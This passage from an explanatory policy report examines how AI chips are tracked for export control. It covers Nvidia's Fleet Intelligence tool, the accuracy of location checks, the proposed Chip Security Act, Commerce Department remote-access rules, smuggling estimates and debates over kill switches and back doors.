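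This could contradict a developer's claim to have used only older chips. It doesn't show where the chips were or whether the developer broke any export rule, since the developer could have rented them abroad. The method also works only on models with published weights, and a developer who knew about it could generate the starting numbers differently.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for managing data centres, in December 2025. The customer installs an agent, a program that collects readings from the GPUs. An Nvidia official quoted by TRT World said the tool would use the GPUs' confidential computing functions and would estimate a GPU's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers.

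CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, relaying a report by The Register, describes a digital certificate that Nvidia builds into every data-centre GPU. A software agent collects power use, temperature, hardware status, configuration and network delay. The GPU's built-in credentials sign these readings, and Nvidia's attestation service checks them.

The service was optional at launch. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer.

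On 30 November Nvidia announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The requirement is meant to let the US Commerce Department audit which chips these providers have and where. Nvidia did not say when the requirement will begin. It will also check customers' sites after delivery.

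Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. An Nvidia spokesperson said tens of millions of GPUs are in service in approved countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. If the tool covers little more than 100,000 of these, it covers about 1 per cent or less.

### What the tool can prove

A GPU's identity has the best protection because it depends on a key inside the chip. However, Nvidia does not claim that its confidential computing defends against advanced physical attacks.

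A quick reply to a location check limits how far away the chip can be, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but a 20-mile radius around Johor Bahru, in southern Malaysia, includes most of Singapore.

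Readings of power, temperature and activity are easier to falsify. The agent runs on the owner's server, and the owner can interfere with the GPU's counters, so a reading with a valid signature may still be false.

A single GPU that stops reporting proves little, because it may have failed. At the failure rate that Cankaya and colleagues assume, about 48 of 100,000 GPUs would fail on an average day. But if several hundred stopped reporting at one customer's site, that would justify a visit. A smuggled GPU might never report, because the buyer would have to install the agent.

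Smugglers can still reveal their chips by accident. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 restricted B300 GPUs at internet addresses in China because someone had left a different Nvidia monitoring tool open to the public. Lava cautioned that the traffic might only have passed through China, so the addresses didn't prove where the chips were.

The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that nearly 60 per cent of the more than 12,000 GPUs in Lava's worldwide sample showed no activity when Lava checked. Idle GPUs are thus too common to be suspicious, but a report of no activity may be false. The timing puzzles could help expose a false report, since a GPU in secret use should return its answers late.

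### What the bills and rules require

The Chip Security Act was still a bill in early December 2026. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, says several lawmakers want to attach it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill.

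The proposal would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. Infobae, an Argentine news site, lists site inspections, sworn statements from companies and signals from the chips themselves as permitted methods. Sworn statements would be the weakest, because they depend on the companies' honesty.

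CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the bill as introduced. Chipmakers would have 180 days to start verifying locations. The Commerce and Defense departments would then study further features, such as tamper protection or throttling (limits on a chip's performance), and could require them within two years. Commerce could also monitor the use of exported chips and collect data from exporters, but these powers would not themselves require each chip to sign usage reports.

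Another clause bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes the clause and its two examples, kill switches and geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside a permitted area). If the final law contained both this clause and the study, Commerce could examine throttling but would struggle to use the law to require it.

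Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter proposal in 2027, according to Infobae. Advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and each chip would have to verify its licence before going online.

Foster's plan would need much more from a chip's hardware than the Chip Security Act would. A location report needs an identity key that nobody has copied. A compulsory licence also needs a licence-checking key and a record of used licences that the owner can't change, and the chip has to read them correctly. The randomised and cross-checked reads described earlier would therefore matter much more for Foster's plan than for tracking.

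The Commerce Department's new rules deal with remote access. According to The Standard, the department announced on 17 November 2026 that it would limit exports of advanced chips to parts of Southeast Asia. Chinese companies have rented computing power in countries there, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that serves customers in countries barred from buying them. Nvidia says it is applying the rules worldwide and supports a law that would give the rules explicit authority. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let Commerce regulate remote use directly.

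| Measure | Location reports | Usage reports | Control of operation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Yes | Power, temperature and other readings | None | Compulsory for some overseas providers, from a date not yet announced |
| Chip Security Act | Yes | Commerce could collect data from exporters | A clause excludes any requirement for kill switches | Before Congress |
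| Commerce rules on remote access | Not the main purpose | Require information about a data centre's customers | Restrict shipments, not operation | Announced in November |
| Foster's plan | Not stated | Not stated | Chips would need a licence to run | Planned for 2027 |

Reports from the chip can do little to enforce the remote-access rules. A GPU could stay in its authorised data centre and report its work accurately while a Chinese company rented it through a shell company. An auditor would need the cloud provider's customer records to discover this.

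The same problem arises with chips sold legally to China. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* cited an estimate that US policy would allow Chinese buyers just under a million H200s. It warned that the controls would depend on credible audits of chips and users inside China, where the United States has limited influence. Proof that such a chip was in China would not show whether an approved customer was using it.

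### Whether tracking is needed and would work

Supporters argue that existing enforcement misses too many smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that traces illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

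Nvidia calls the diversion insignificant, at less than half of 1 per cent in recent court cases. But court cases cover only smuggling that investigators have found. In Tavenner's interview, Jacob Feldgoise of CSET says nobody knows whether 50 or 90 per cent remains hidden. The total would be five times larger if 90 per cent were hidden than if 50 per cent were. If half of 1 per cent of the 20 million GPUs Nvidia says are in service were diverted, that would be 100,000 chips, ten times the number in Petrie's threat model.

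In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the bill's requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. An earlier letter from industry groups had asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. Critics also said 180 days was too short because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years.

Supporters reply that tracking doesn't need a new chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s and an estimate that a firmware update could take as little as six months and cost less than $1 million. The system might also need 100 to 500 servers at known locations, at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could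 meet the requirements, but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it.

Published demonstrations have estimated the location of GPUs, so the industry's objection is weak if it means that nobody knows how to do this. But those GPUs were cooperative, and there appears to be no public test in which attackers tried to copy a key or substitute a decoy. The objection is therefore stronger if it means that nobody has shown the method works against a determined smuggler.

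CSET compared five kinds of location check, including video inspections and satellite positioning. It concluded that only physical inspections and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. That result depends on the simulations' assumptions, and Feldgoise acknowledges that timed signals have serious limitations. CSET would reserve physical inspections for following up suspicious cases.

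Another criticism is that a chip's location reveals too little about how it is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. It also calls real-time tracking unworkable at scale. Occasional checks would be easier and could still reveal that a chip had left the country, but they wouldn't show how it was being used.

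### Off-switches and back doors

Nvidia opposes building kill switches or back doors into its GPUs and worries that overseas customers will stop trusting chips that a foreign government might control. Critics of the Chip Security Act add that customers might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

The location check in the Chip Security Act doesn't need an off-switch, and the bill has a clause against requiring one. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can't switch off GPUs, even if Nvidia discovers they were smuggled. 3DTested's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* describes the software as purely observational. An authority that found a diverted GPU would have to act against the people who moved it or restrict their future supply.

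This reply doesn't work for Foster's plan, because whoever issues the licences has an off-switch in practice. Long licences or shared control over refusals would reduce but not remove the risks to lawful owners described earlier.

China is concerned that tracking could give the United States access to Chinese systems. Its cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about possible back doors, and Nvidia denied that its chips have any. Supporters of tracking say a timed signal doesn't expose the data a GPU is processing or reveal its exact location. TRT World cites security specialists who say location checks can protect customers' confidentiality.

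That answer covers the timed signal well but the software around it less completely. Fleet Intelligence collects much more than a delay, and readings of power and activity could reveal how busy a company's data centre is. Monitoring software can also have flaws. The tool that exposed the B300s disclosed GPU models and device identifiers without requiring a password, and Lava found a separate flaw, since fixed, that let outsiders crash it. Neither problem was a deliberate back door, but a Chinese operator has no easy way to confirm that a closed chip or its firmware doesn't contain one. A location check that needed only a nonce, a signed reply and a clock would give that operator much less to worry about.
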